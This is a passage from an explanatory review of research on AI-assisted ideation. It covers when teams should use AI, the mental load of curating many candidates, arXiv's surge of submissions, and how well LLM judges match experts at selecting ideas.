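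Professionals with AI only in the first stage led people without AI by 2.7 points on novelty after that stage, but the lead shrank to about 1.6 points by the end. The raters had first compared rough sketches with polished AI images, which probably exaggerated the early lead. Even so, the final gain of about 1.6 points from early AI was larger than the 0.6 points from late AI.

### The same 15 minutes, before or after selection

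In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave people a large pool of candidates at different times and tracked what they kept, which none of these experiments did. They formed 148 teams of three students at a Chinese university. Each team had to combine two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar, into one or more creative, feasible products.

The teams had 15 minutes to search for ideas without making final decisions, 15 minutes to select the best and develop them, and 10 minutes to review the result. The researchers randomly assigned each team to a schedule for using the Chinese LLM DeepSeek V3.2. Four experts then scored every proposal for creativity without knowing the team's schedule. Originality counted for 70 percent of the score, and appropriateness and elaboration for the rest.

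| When the team had AI | Creativity score | Ideas in the pool before selection | Proposals submitted | Final text that matched material from before selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.39 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 22% |
| During search | 4.88 | 19.8 | 2.9 | 71% |
| During selection | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5% |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 32% |
| During search, with a warning | 4.71 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 51% |

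Teams that had AI during search scored 0.36 points higher than teams that had it during selection (g = 0.62, p = 0.018), although both groups sent the AI about the same number of requests. The p-value rises to 0.048 with the correction Huang and colleagues had planned for eight comparisons, and to about 0.1 with stricter corrections. The result is good evidence, but other researchers should repeat the experiment.

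Early access to AI expanded the pool from about 4 ideas to 20, which the teams then cut to about 3 proposals. Almost all the extra ideas came from the AI. The teams' own written ideas fell from 3.9 to 1.3, so the AI replaced much of their thinking.

Teams that first got AI during selection submitted 73 percent more proposals than teams without it, but the average proposal was not detectably better. The difference was 0.13 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.46, so a gain almost as large as the one from early access is still possible.

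Teams that had AI throughout did as well as teams that had it only during search, so on this evidence a company has no reason to switch AI off when selection begins. The important thing is that the team has already used it by then.

The warning told teams that the AI's output might be inaccurate and encouraged them to discuss it. The warning cut the share of the final text that closely matched the AI's output from 65 to 47 percent but had no clear effect on quality.

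### Why might late ideas help less?

Huang and colleagues explain the result with a model of how teams choose. A team has *n* ideas of its own, and AI adds another *a* ideas if it is available during search. The team keeps the best *k*. *M(n)* is the expected average quality of the best *k* out of *n* ideas, and *μ* is the average quality of all ideas, which the model assumes is the same for people and AI.

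The team then has a limited amount of time, B, to develop what it kept. It divides this time equally among its proposals. Development adds quality h, which increases with the time spent on a proposal, but by less with each extra minute. AI that is available during selection can help with development, which has the same effect as β extra units of time. It can also supply new ideas, and the team keeps r of them without comparing them with the others. The expected quality of the average proposal is then:

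no AI = M(n) + h(B/k)

early AI = M(n + a) + h(B/k)

late AI = [k × M(n) + r × μ] / (k + r) + h((B + β)/(k + r))

This example considers only the effect of selection, leaving out development. It assumes that idea quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that teams always keep the best two ideas. The best two of 4 ideas have an average quality of 0.66. If AI adds 16 ideas before selection, the best two of 20 average 1.64.

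If the AI arrives after the team has chosen its best two of four ideas, and the team adds two AI ideas without comparing them, those two average 0. The four proposals then average (2 × 0.66 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.33, below the 0.66 the team would get without AI. Early access gives an average 1.31 higher, of which 0.98 comes from choosing from a larger pool and 0.33 from not diluting the chosen ideas. The late team also has to divide its development time among four proposals instead of two.

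Keeping an idea without comparing it can make sense near a deadline. Comparing takes time away from developing the proposals the team already has, and each minute is worth more when few remain. In one numerical example from *Too Late to Prune*, a team should compare a new idea only if about half of the selection stage is left. The researchers had also given the teams a reason to add proposals by telling them that quantity would count a little towards their score.

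The model also predicts that a team with two weak proposals is more likely to ask for new ideas late than a team with two excellent ones, which has little to gain from another average proposal. During selection, teams that had just received AI used 29 percent of their requests to ask for new ideas, compared with 11 percent for teams that had already used it during search. The teams with earlier access mostly asked for help with ideas they already had. Both groups had the same AI, with the same instructions, for the same 15 minutes. Some of the first requests from teams new to the AI were probably attempts to find out what it could do, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded each team's first three requests.

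Teams had another difficulty, because only the person who made a request could see the AI's reply. About 10 percent of the ideas that the AI gave late teams went into the submission without appearing in the team's chat, compared with 4 percent for early teams. Teammates could not compare those ideas with the alternatives first.

### Where the data depart from the model

At first sight, the model fits the early teams well. Huang and colleagues estimate that the true quality of proposals had a standard deviation of 0.47 points. Multiplying this by the 0.98 gain in the example gives a predicted gain of 0.46 points, close to the 0.49 points that early teams gained over teams without AI.

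The predicted gain matches the observed gain only if teams select perfectly, and groups in other experiments have fallen far short of that. With a selection accuracy of 0.3, the larger pool would add only 0.14 points, less than a third of the observed gain. The early teams also kept nearly three proposals instead of two. The best three of 20 average 1.47, which reduces the predicted gain to 0.38 points even with perfect selection. Something besides the number of ideas probably helped, such as better ideas from the AI or more time to develop them.

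The late teams differ more clearly from the example. They mostly replaced the ideas they had chosen with AI ideas, rather than adding to them. Only 11 percent of their earlier ideas reappeared in the submission, compared with 32 percent for teams without AI. Under the model, if they had replaced the best two of four ideas with unscreened ones of average quality, their proposals would have scored about 0.31 points below those of teams without AI, unless AI also helped with development. The confidence interval rules out a loss that large.

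One possible reason is that the teams had chosen their own ideas poorly, so they lost little by discarding them. Proposals from before selection were rated no higher than later ones, which supports this explanation. But if teams select poorly, a larger pool can't have helped the early teams as much as the model implies. Alternatively, the AI's ideas may have been better than the students', or the AI may have improved the late proposals enough to make up for the lack of selection. The late proposals were at least as detailed as those of teams without AI, which fits the last explanation but contradicts the prediction that each late proposal would be less developed.

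The experiment shows that the schedule affected quality, but not that it did so by changing the size of the pool. Among teams on the same schedule, those with larger pools did not keep a larger or smaller share of their ideas, and those that asked for more new ideas late did not submit more proposals.

Late access also looks better if a company plans to choose again among the submitted proposals. In the worked example, the best of the late team's four proposals has an expected quality of 1.27, compared with 1.03 without AI and 1.87 with early AI. The experiment found the same order, with the best proposal scoring 0.43 points higher with late AI than without AI, and 0.65 points higher with early AI than without it. Some of the late teams' gain is probably an illusion, because the highest of several imperfect ratings tends to rise with the number of proposals. But a company that can recognise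 the best proposal may still benefit from late AI.

### AI judges missed the difference

Huang and colleagues also had ten LLMs, including GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, score the proposals with the experts' criteria. Like the experts, the LLMs rated proposals made with AI higher than those made without it. But the experts scored early-access teams 0.59 standard deviations above late-access teams, while the LLMs scored them 0.08 below, which is indistinguishable from zero.

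Each extra proposal a team submitted was associated with a drop of 0.18 points in the experts' average score and 0.06 points in the LLMs'. This difference explains only about a sixth of the disagreement between the two panels over timing. Most of the disagreement came from how they judged the same proposals, since the experts found the late ones less original and less suited to their purpose and the LLMs did not.

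The LLMs agreed with one another much more than the experts did. The reliability of their average score was 0.91, compared with 0.44 for the four experts. But judges can also agree because they all miss the same things. Nobody built or sold the products, so no outside result can show which panel was right. A company whose customers resemble the experts could be misled if it used AI both to produce ideas and to judge when to produce them.

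### Does selection explain the conflict between the studies?

Huang and colleagues argue that it matters whether AI ideas arrive before or after people choose, and that the earlier studies conflict only if researchers measure timing by the clock. In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, AI helped the designers before they had settled on an idea and slowed the experts afterwards. In *Timing Matters*, both groups used GPT-4 before choosing an idea, so the difference between them reflects fixation.

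The designers partly fit this account. Professionals who had AI while coming up with ideas tried about twice as many as those without it (3.7 against 1.9) but still took only about one into the next stage. The early teams also enlarged the pool and then cut it down. But students without design training also gained from AI after they had chosen an idea. This is consistent with the model if AI helps enough with development, and an image generator can greatly help someone who can't draw. We therefore need to know what people use AI for when it arrives late, as well as whether they have already chosen an idea.

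*Timing Matters* can't test the account, because its participants had no separate selection stage. A simpler way to reconcile it with *Too Late to Prune* is that the two studies measured different things. In both, people who had AI from the start came up with fewer ideas of their own. Qin and colleagues counted that as a drawback, while the experts in *Too Late to Prune* rated only the finished proposals, which were better. Early AI can therefore improve the result even when it reduces people's own contribution.

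The time available to people better explains the plastic-pollution experiment. It had no separate selection stage either, yet earlier suggestions still worked better, probably because people had longer to use them. Su and colleagues cite similar evidence from Zhi and colleagues (2026), who found that early access to an LLM improved critical thinking when people were short of time but could impair it when they had enough. Neither explanation accounts for the story-writing trial, where AI did harm whether it came first or second.

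*Too Late to Prune* can't separate the effect of the selection stage from the effect of time, because selection always began at minute 15. Early teams had 25 minutes left after their AI session, and late teams had 10. The AI was also instructed to offer as many ideas as possible during search but to refine and evaluate ideas during selection, so the late teams were asking for new ideas from an AI that had been instructed to work on existing ones.

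The teams with AI throughout provide some evidence that elapsed time isn't the whole explanation, since they used the same 15 minutes of selection differently from the late teams. A better test would delay selection until minute 30 for some teams and give them AI from minute 15 to minute 30, the same minutes as the late teams but before they choose. If their proposals were as good as the early teams', getting AI before selection would matter more than getting it early in the session.

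For now, a sensible schedule starts with each person spending a few minutes writing down ideas. The team then uses AI to add more ideas and compares all the candidates together. After that, it uses AI mainly to develop the ideas it has kept. None of these experiments tested the whole sequence, and *The Hidden Cost of Human-First Collaboration*, a preprint, questions whether having people go first still helps once they are elaborating an idea. If a good AI idea turns up after the team has chosen, the team can compare it with its weakest proposal and keep the better one.

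## Does curating reduce mental effort or add to it?

A team that uses AI to enlarge its pool of ideas does less inventing and more reading. Generating the ideas takes almost no effort, but someone still has to write the prompts, read and compare the results, and check any facts they depend on.

By a rough calculation, curating AI ideas saves a team little time if every member reads all of them. In the experiment by Girotra and colleagues, groups of four came up with about 28 ideas in half an hour, or roughly one idea per four minutes of each person's time. Reading a 70-word AI idea takes about 18 seconds, so a person can read about 15 in the time it takes to think of one. If one member reads 100 AI ideas for the whole team, the team saves about an hour and a half of its two hours of combined work. If all four members read all 100, it saves almost nothing, even before counting the time needed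 to compare and check the ideas.

A minute of reading may still be less tiring than a minute of inventing, so researchers also ask people how hard the work felt.

### Does design work feel easier with AI?

*Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers' cognitive load* (Fu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared working on the same design challenge with AI-generated content, with another designer, and with a prepared set of pictures. Participants first came up with ideas and then developed them. They filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, and the researchers recorded their eye movements and heart rate.

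At the idea stage, participants reported less mental demand with AI than when they worked with another designer. Their eyes also travelled shorter paths, which the researchers interpret as a more efficient search, but looking at fewer alternatives would also shorten the path. At the development stage the differences were smaller. AI and the prepared pictures both reduced workload, but AI helped more with novelty, while the pictures helped designers more in resolving the design.

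Working with another designer takes mental effort because people have to explain their ideas, listen and agree. Some of the effort saved at the idea stage may therefore come from not having to work with a colleague.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design*, compared generating images with AI to looking up existing buildings. In spring 2024, 36 students from a range of subjects spent 30 minutes sketching a research laboratory without outside help, then another 30 minutes revising the sketch. For the revision, half of them generated pictures with DALL-E 3, an image model inside ChatGPT, and half searched ArchDaily, a website of real buildings. Eight judges scored the sketches from 1 to 5.

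| Average score | ArchDaily, first sketch | ArchDaily, revision | DALL-E 3, first sketch | DALL-E 3, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 2.79 | 2.88 | 2.78 | 2.84 |
| Quality of the sketch | 2.92 | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.90 |
| Confidence in one's own creativity | 3.54 | 3.74 | 3.80 | 3.57 |

Workload rose slightly in both groups, and the difference between them was close to zero. But with so few students, the data are compatible with AI reducing workload by as much as 0.74 standard deviations or increasing it by as much as 0.60. The difference in quality was not significant either, but the judges' average scores had a reliability of only about 0.2, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference.

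Parts of the workload score also differed in opposite directions, which the overall score doesn't show. Compared with the ArchDaily group, students with DALL-E 3 reported less physical demand (by 0.55 standard deviations) and probably more frustration (by 0.76, with a confidence interval that just includes zero). The DALL-E 3 students typed an average of 110 words, and the ArchDaily group typed 9. DALL-E 3 could draw a building for them, but they had to put into words what they wanted and what was wrong with the result, as when one student wrote, "Too spiky, try again."

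Some ways of prompting may take less mental effort than others. Students who more often asked DALL-E 3 to build on an earlier picture, or told it what to fix, tended to report larger falls in workload (correlations of −0.57 and −0.52). But only 16 students had usable recordings, and neither correlation remained significant after Xiao and colleagues corrected for testing eight kinds of prompt.

Students who used DALL-E 3 also lost some confidence in their general creativity, while the ArchDaily group gained some. The two changes differed by 0.54 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. Xiao and colleagues suggest that students may judge themselves more harshly after working with such a capable system, or feel less sure which ideas were their own. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

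The two experiments compared AI with different alternatives, which may help explain their different results. AI reduced mental demand compared with working with another designer, but made no clear difference to workload compared with browsing photographs. Much of the reduction in mental demand may come from having something to look at, whoever made it.

Having more to choose from can also feel like extra work. Xiao and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues compared ordinary text prompts in GPT-4 with an interface that offered structured choices. Designers, artists and film directors preferred the interface because it gave them more control. People from other fields preferred typing, which felt less demanding and spared them a series of design decisions.

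### When low effort is a bad sign

A curator who takes the first of 50 slogans that sounds right will report a lower mental load than one who compares them all, but only because they skipped most of the work. People can also report a higher load when they produce better work, as those who answered GPT-4.1's questions did in the car-parts experiment.

Surveys suggest that many people think less when they supervise AI. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people such as analysts and programmers who work mainly with information. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recount that workers who were more confident in the AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own abilities kept scrutinising its output.

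This is a correlation between self-reports. Some of the confidence may be deserved, since it makes sense to check less when the AI is reliable. However, curators may also feel confident when the candidates are fluent but poor. Ghosh and colleagues conclude from this and other research that people often disengage when the AI most needs supervision.

Their experiment tested whether a small interruption could prevent this. They asked 214 people to review an AI system's plan and draft for a writing task. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without increasing cognitive load. Doing both tasks brought no further benefit.

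Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their impressions were a poor guide to what worked. An earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that the measures that did most to stop people following wrong AI advice were often the ones they considered frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chooses review software by asking staff which version feels easiest could end up with the one that leads them to check the least.

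None of this establishes how tiring it is to supervise AI all day. The students in the architecture experiment used DALL-E 3 for only half an hour, and the survey relied on people's recollections of their work.

### How many candidates can a person compare?

Choice overload is the idea in psychology that too many options make people choose badly, feel unhappy with their choice or give up choosing. The best-known evidence is a 2000 study in which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a shop with either 24 jams or 6. About 30 percent of the people who stopped at the small display bought a jar, compared with 3 percent at the large one, and UCLA Anderson Review notes that the larger display sold less jam.

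Later research has not supported a general rule that more choice is harmful. In 2010, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, because extra options helped in some experiments and hurt in others. A 2015 meta-analysis by Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman found that overload is more likely when options are hard to compare, the decision is difficult, preferences are unclear, or people have to choose instead of just browsing.

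A curator with 100 similar candidates and a vague brief meets all of these conditions. Writing down what the work is for before looking at the candidates would at least make the curator's preferences clearer.

Newer studies are just as mixed:

- Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, gave more than 2,248 people £2.50 each and let them donate to real charities. Offering more charities raised the average donation by about 4p, from a base of around £1.59.
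- In *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024), satisfaction was highest with 12 options. With more than that, people increasingly felt overwhelmed and confused.
- In *Decisions with ChatGPT*, people tended to respond well to as many as 60 recommendations from ChatGPT, and they reacted differently to long lists from a person.

These studies measured whether people bought, gave or felt satisfied. A curator also needs to pick a good candidate, and someone can be satisfied with a poor choice.

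Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, came closer to measuring this. They had 156 students, including 29 drone hobbyists, choose the best AI-generated drone from sets of 2, 8 and 16. Each set came with a different task, such as monitoring wildfires. Students saw every set three times: as 3D pictures, as performance figures, and as both. The researchers defined the best drone as the one that best combined hover time, lift and cost in a simulator.

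Students were less accurate with 8 or 16 drones than with 2, regardless of how the drones were shown. Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger sets exceeded the students' working memory, which may hold only about four objects at a time. They recommend limiting how many options a tool shows at once.

The comparison exaggerates the harm, because a guess is less likely to be right with a larger set. Given only performance figures, about 97 percent of students picked the better of 2 drones (a calculation from the published statistics), and 42 percent picked the best of 16. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time with 2 drones and 6 percent with 16. The smaller set was also unusually easy because, as one student pointed out, the better drone beat the other on every measure. Each set had its own task and drones, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of set size.

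A curator who is less likely to find the very best candidate in a larger pool can still get as good a result, because the second-best of 16 may be better than the best of 2. A curator with a selection accuracy of 0.9 who picks from two candidates gains 0.51 standard deviations, according to the formula for the gain from choosing. With 16 candidates, an accuracy of only 0.29 gives the same gain. A curator's accuracy could therefore fall by two thirds before the larger pool gave a worse result, though reading it would take eight times as long.

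What the students saw mattered at least as much as the number of drones. With two drones, 97 percent of students picked the better one when they saw only the figures, about 65 percent when they saw both figures and pictures, and 11 percent when they saw only the pictures. The better drone looked odd, and 55 students who had chosen it from the figures switched to the more conventional-looking one after seeing the pictures. They may have had good reasons, since a simulator can miss practical problems such as difficult maintenance. Even so, extra information can make a choice harder without making it better. Xu and colleagues suggest showing the figures first and the pictures later.

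Curators can also make comparing easier by keeping a current favourite and comparing each new candidate only with that one. For sixteen candidates, this takes 15 comparisons, whereas comparing every possible pair would take 120, more than anyone can keep in mind. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends limiting the number of options and adding a short description of what distinguishes each one, so that people don't have to work out the differences themselves.

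### Do busy evaluators avoid novel ideas?

De Freitas and colleagues argue that a heavy mental load makes evaluators more wary of novel ideas, because an unfamiliar idea takes more effort to understand.

Their main evidence comes from *Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017), which covers all 556 research proposals that employees of a large engineering consultancy submitted from 2006 to 2008. Panels of senior staff decided how much of the requested money each proposal would get. They funded 244 in full and rejected 126.

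To measure novelty, the researchers listed the technical keywords in each proposal and calculated the share of keyword pairs that never appeared together in the company's directory of staff expertise. A proposal on how the colour of lighting affects absenteeism, for example, would score highly. Funding rose with novelty up to a score of about 0.26 and then fell. About 39 percent of proposals scored above that.

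The researchers measured a panel's workload by the total length of the other proposals at the same meeting. When workload was one standard deviation above average, panels favoured a lower level of novelty, and funding fell more steeply as novelty rose above that level.

Criscuolo and colleagues conclude that busy panels retreat to familiar ideas, but their published coefficients suggest that these panels may instead have favoured proposals of middling novelty more strongly. A heavier workload also counted against the least novel proposals. Compared with a proposal of middling novelty, one at the 25th percentile lost about as much as one at the 90th.

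A second test gives better evidence of a bias against novelty. The researchers knew the order of discussion for one panel, which handled 267 of the proposals. Novel proposals did worse when they came up late in a meeting. In the estimates, a late position reduced funding only for proposals with a novelty score above about 0.34, roughly the most novel sixth. Tiredness would explain this well, but nobody randomised the order, so whoever drew up the agenda may have left the doubtful proposals until last.

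The panels' workload was not much greater than a curator's would be. Criscuolo and colleagues report that panels considered an average of 44 proposals at once, with about 1,300 characters in each. That comes to around 10,000 words, compared with 7,000 for a pool of 100 AI ideas. (The panels handled 913 proposals of all kinds in 104 meetings, or about nine per meeting, so the figure of 44 is probably an average over proposals, most of which came up at large meetings.)

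The study covers one company and has no data on what became of the projects, so we can't tell whether the panels were wrong to avoid the most novel ones. If a company wants novelty, Criscuolo and colleagues suggest meeting whenever a set number of proposals has arrived, instead of on fixed dates. They also found that panels with more varied expertise were more willing to fund novel work. A curator working alone could read a large pool in batches and start with the strangest candidates.

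### When institutions run out of readers

A curator can ask a model for fewer candidates, but a journal or archive can't control how much other people send it. arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to screen submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, about one for every four or five submissions.

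On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Previously, papers took long enough to write that most people didn't submit more than moderators could handle.

The cap did not reduce total submissions in its first month. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October. That is 4 percent more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by less than 1 percent. Submissions might have grown faster without the cap, and one month is too short to tell.

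A limit of two papers may have only a small effect. It makes no difference to people who submit one, and the science blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting.

The cap also ignores quality, so it stops a careful researcher from posting a third good paper but lets somebody else post two bad ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that the moderators' time, instead of the amount of science being done, now determines how much work enters the record. She argues that researchers with AI tools can get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. On this view, some of the extra papers are a benefit of AI, whereas telescoper thinks AI mostly makes it easy to flood the archive with boilerplate.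 The submission figures can't settle the disagreement because they show only how many papers were submitted.

Other measures target quality more directly, but someone has to do the checking. The Decoder reports that arXiv had already begun requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first, which eases the load on its moderators by moving the work to journals and conferences. arXiv also introduced a ban for authors who submit unchecked AI content. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) reports doubts about whether staff can enforce the ban at arXiv's scale, especially as its mission is to share papers quickly, not to check their quality.

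Direct evidence on quality is limited. ChatAI describes a study in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that the share with invented references rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Even at the 2026 rate, a moderator has to check hundreds of sound reference lists to find each bad one.

Too many submissions can overwhelm editors even when bad work is easy to recognise. In February 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories for several weeks. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had counted about 500 machine-written submissions that month, alongside about 700 others. He thought the machine-written stories were very bad, so they were unlikely to displace good ones in the magazine, but someone still had to open each one to find that out. The closure also prevented human writers from submitting their stories.

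## Can AI do the selecting as well?

If people don't have time to read everything AI produces, a company or journal could have AI read it too. How well this works depends largely on whether software can check quality mechanically. Software can verify that a proof is valid or that a design stays within its weight limit, but it has no such test for whether a story is moving or a product will sell.

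### When a program can check the answer

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported the release in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Roughly one problem in eleven led to something OpenAI thought worth posting.

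The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 percent of papers have computer-checkable proof code. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions and earlier results. Its selection accuracy is effectively 1 for judging whether a proof is valid.

This reliability matters most when good candidates are rare. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 10 are valid, and a careful reader accepts all the valid ones but also 5 percent of the others. The reader will accept about 60 proofs, of which only one in six will be valid. If the model writes the proofs as Lean code, Lean will accept only the 10 valid ones.

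The three papers that OpenAI withdrew contained a sign error. Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign, so the mistake was probably in text that no Lean code covered.

People still had to choose the 4,000 problems, and they have to read the roughly 400 papers that came without code. When there is code, a mathematician still needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Lean also doesn't rank theorems by interest, so people have to judge which of the 372 results deserve a seminar or a follow-up, much as they would when choosing among product ideas.

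In most creative work, a program can check only part of what matters. It can count the syllables in a haiku or simulate how long a drone will hover. These checks can remove some candidates before anyone reviews them, but a haiku with the right number of syllables can still be dull.

### How closely do AI judges match experts?

A research proposal can't be checked mechanically until someone carries it out. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, therefore compared AI judges with experts' preferences. They gave 24 AI systems (14 LLMs and ten versions of LLM-based research agents) the titles and abstracts of the papers cited in a published article, and asked for a new method. Then 105 computer science researchers made more than 6,000 pairwise comparisons of proposals from different systems, without knowing which systems had written them. They judged overall quality by choosing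 the proposal they would rather spend time and resources developing.

Fourteen LLMs, all released in 2024 or 2025, then judged the same pairs. An LLM scored a point for making the same choice as the expert and half a point if the expert had called a tie.

| Criterion | Weakest AI judge | Best AI judge | Random guessing | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 59.5% | 72.6% | 50.6% | 56.8% |
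| Novelty | 60.0% | 68.5% | 51.3% | 54.4% |
| Feasibility | 54.9% | 64.6% | 51.7% | 53.8% |
| Significance | 56.3% | 65.7% | 51.9% | 56.5% |
| Specificity | 58.8% | 69.3% | 51.1% | 55.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that LLMs cannot yet reliably reproduce expert preferences. But no judge can score 100 percent when the experts disagree with one another, so a fairer standard is how often a second expert would make the same choice. Every AI judge matched an expert's overall preference more often than another expert did (last column).

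That comparison makes the AI judges look better than they should, because the experts probably agreed with one another more than 56.8 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6, which for a choice between two options would normally mean agreement of around 80 percent. By a rough calculation, the systems on the leaderboard they built from the votes could not have ended up so far apart unless experts agreed on at least 63 percent of pairs. The published figures therefore don't show whether the best AI judge is about as good a stand-in for an expert as another expert would be, or somewhat worse.

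These scores can also be converted into selection accuracy. If impressions and quality both follow bell curves, a judge that orders 59.5 percent of pairs correctly has an accuracy of about 0.3, and one that orders 72.6 percent correctly has an accuracy of about 0.65. With 100 candidates, the first judge would produce a gain of 0.75 standard deviations and the second a gain of 1.6.

But a curator shouldn't expect 0.65 from an AI judge, because the two proposals in each pair came from different systems, and some systems were much better than others. Someone who ignored the proposals and always picked the system that ranked higher on the leaderboard would score about 71 percent, by another rough calculation from the ratings. Only one of the 14 AI judges beat that. The strong systems' proposals tended to include equations, algorithms and plans for experiments, while the weak ones often read like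 abstracts, so a judge could do well by recognising these features. In a pool of 100 ideas from one model, that clue mostly disappears.

Being good at generating ideas did not make a model good at judging them. GPT-5.1 finished first on the leaderboard but matched the experts' overall preference only 64.3 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best judge, finished tenth. A company that picks a model to generate ideas should therefore test separately whether the same model can choose among them. Hirota and colleagues also caution that, in earlier research, LLMs tended to favour text similar to their own.

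Some of the AI judges' verdicts also depended on the order of the proposals. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two proposals in 500 comparisons, GPT-4o gave the same verdict only 45 percent of the time, compared with 71 to 93 percent for ten other models. Running every comparison in both orders costs little and shows which verdicts are unstable. The AI judges and the experts chose longer proposals at similar rates. Between systems of similar strength, the AI judges chose the longer proposal in 51 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the criterion, and the experts in 53 to 59 percent.

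Agreement was lowest on feasibility, which matters because AI-generated research ideas have tended to disappoint when researchers carried them out. Even an AI judge that matched the experts perfectly would repeat their mistakes about which proposals will work.

### Rejecting bad ideas and finding the best one

LLMs judging product ideas were also better at coarse distinctions than fine ones. In the team experiment by Huang and colleagues, some teams had AI while searching for ideas. Ten LLMs scored those teams' proposals 0.70 standard deviations above proposals from teams without AI, close to the experts' figure of 0.79. But the LLMs missed the smaller effect of when a team got AI.

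*Can AI Help in Ideation* found the same gap with much simpler software. It used 4,191 ideas from 21 contests in which companies asked the public for suggestions. A basic statistical model could efficiently screen out the ideas experts considered bad. Even the best of the earlier models, which researchers had built from theories of what makes an idea good, could not reproduce the experts' choice of the best ones. These models predate the use of LLMs as judges, so their results are weak evidence about what current systems can do. But picking the best ideas is generally harder than screening out bad ones, because the best ideas in a pool differ less from the runners-up than from the worst.

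Part of the problem may be that an AI judge has no information about whose taste to follow. When Hirota and colleagues gave Qwen3 models, a family of open-weight LLMs, only the written scoring guide, the models' agreement with the experts was close to chance on many criteria. Adding an expert's own past scores helped the bigger models more, and no model received more than nine examples.

A curator could use this by scoring about ten candidates and having a model sort the rest based on those scores. The model would copy the curator's blind spots as well as their taste. The scored examples would also go out of date, since Zhang and colleagues found that scientists' judgements of AI ideas drift over time.

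### Letting AI make the shortlist

An AI judge can be useful without being better than a person. If a curator with a selection accuracy of 0.3 reads all 100 candidates and picks one, the expected gain over a random pick is 0.75 standard deviations. If an AI judge with the same accuracy first cuts the pool to 20, and its errors are independent of the curator's, the expected gain rises to about 0.94 and the curator does a fifth of the reading. The curator's expected gain is higher with the shortlist than from reading everything as long as the AI judge's accuracy is above about 0.14.

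The improvement comes from combining two opinions that are wrong in different ways. If the AI judge and the curator both overrate confident prose, for example, the second opinion adds less. A curator who sees only the AI judge's shortlist also can't tell whether it rejected good candidates. Reading a few of the rejects at random would at least show how often good ones are among them.

Kireyev, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening*, studied a shortlist of this kind in advertising contests. They trained a model on experts' past ratings and sponsors' final choices, then used it to decide which ideas people should read first. Reordering the ideas cut the number of reviews by 28.4 percent.

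Most of this gain required no AI judgement of the ideas. Suppose three experts give one slogan 9, 4 and 5, and another 5, 7 and 7. The second has the higher average, 6.3 to 6. But if the first expert's past ratings have closely matched sponsors' choices, the model might give that expert 60 percent of the weight and the others 20 percent each. The first slogan then scores 7.2 and the second 5.8. Any company that keeps records of its experts' ratings and its clients' decisions could try this with ordinary statistics.

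Kireyev and colleagues attribute 3.8 percent of the reduction to the LLM's output. This could mean 3.8 of the 28.4 percentage points, which is about an eighth of the reduction, or 3.8 percent of the reduction, which is about one percentage point. Either way, the LLM added little to what the experts had already noticed.

The LLM was more useful as a replacement for experts than as an addition to the full panel. With its ratings, the platform could have done without 5 out of 10 experts, compared with 3 using the statistical model alone. An LLM whose ratings reflect the same things as the experts' adds little when all of them are present, but can fill in when some are missing. The experts whose ratings it reproduced best were not necessarily the poorest judges, so a company couldn't drop its worst raters and expect the LLM to replace them. People would still make up half the panel, and the sponsors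 would still choose the winners.

### Should the AI judge give its reasons?

In the advertising study, AI affected the order in which people saw the ideas. AI can also recommend a decision on each idea, and the wording of that recommendation matters. Lane and colleagues tested this with MIT Solve, an organisation that runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In 2024, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 entries to its competition on fairer access to health care, deciding whether each met the minimum standard for the next round.

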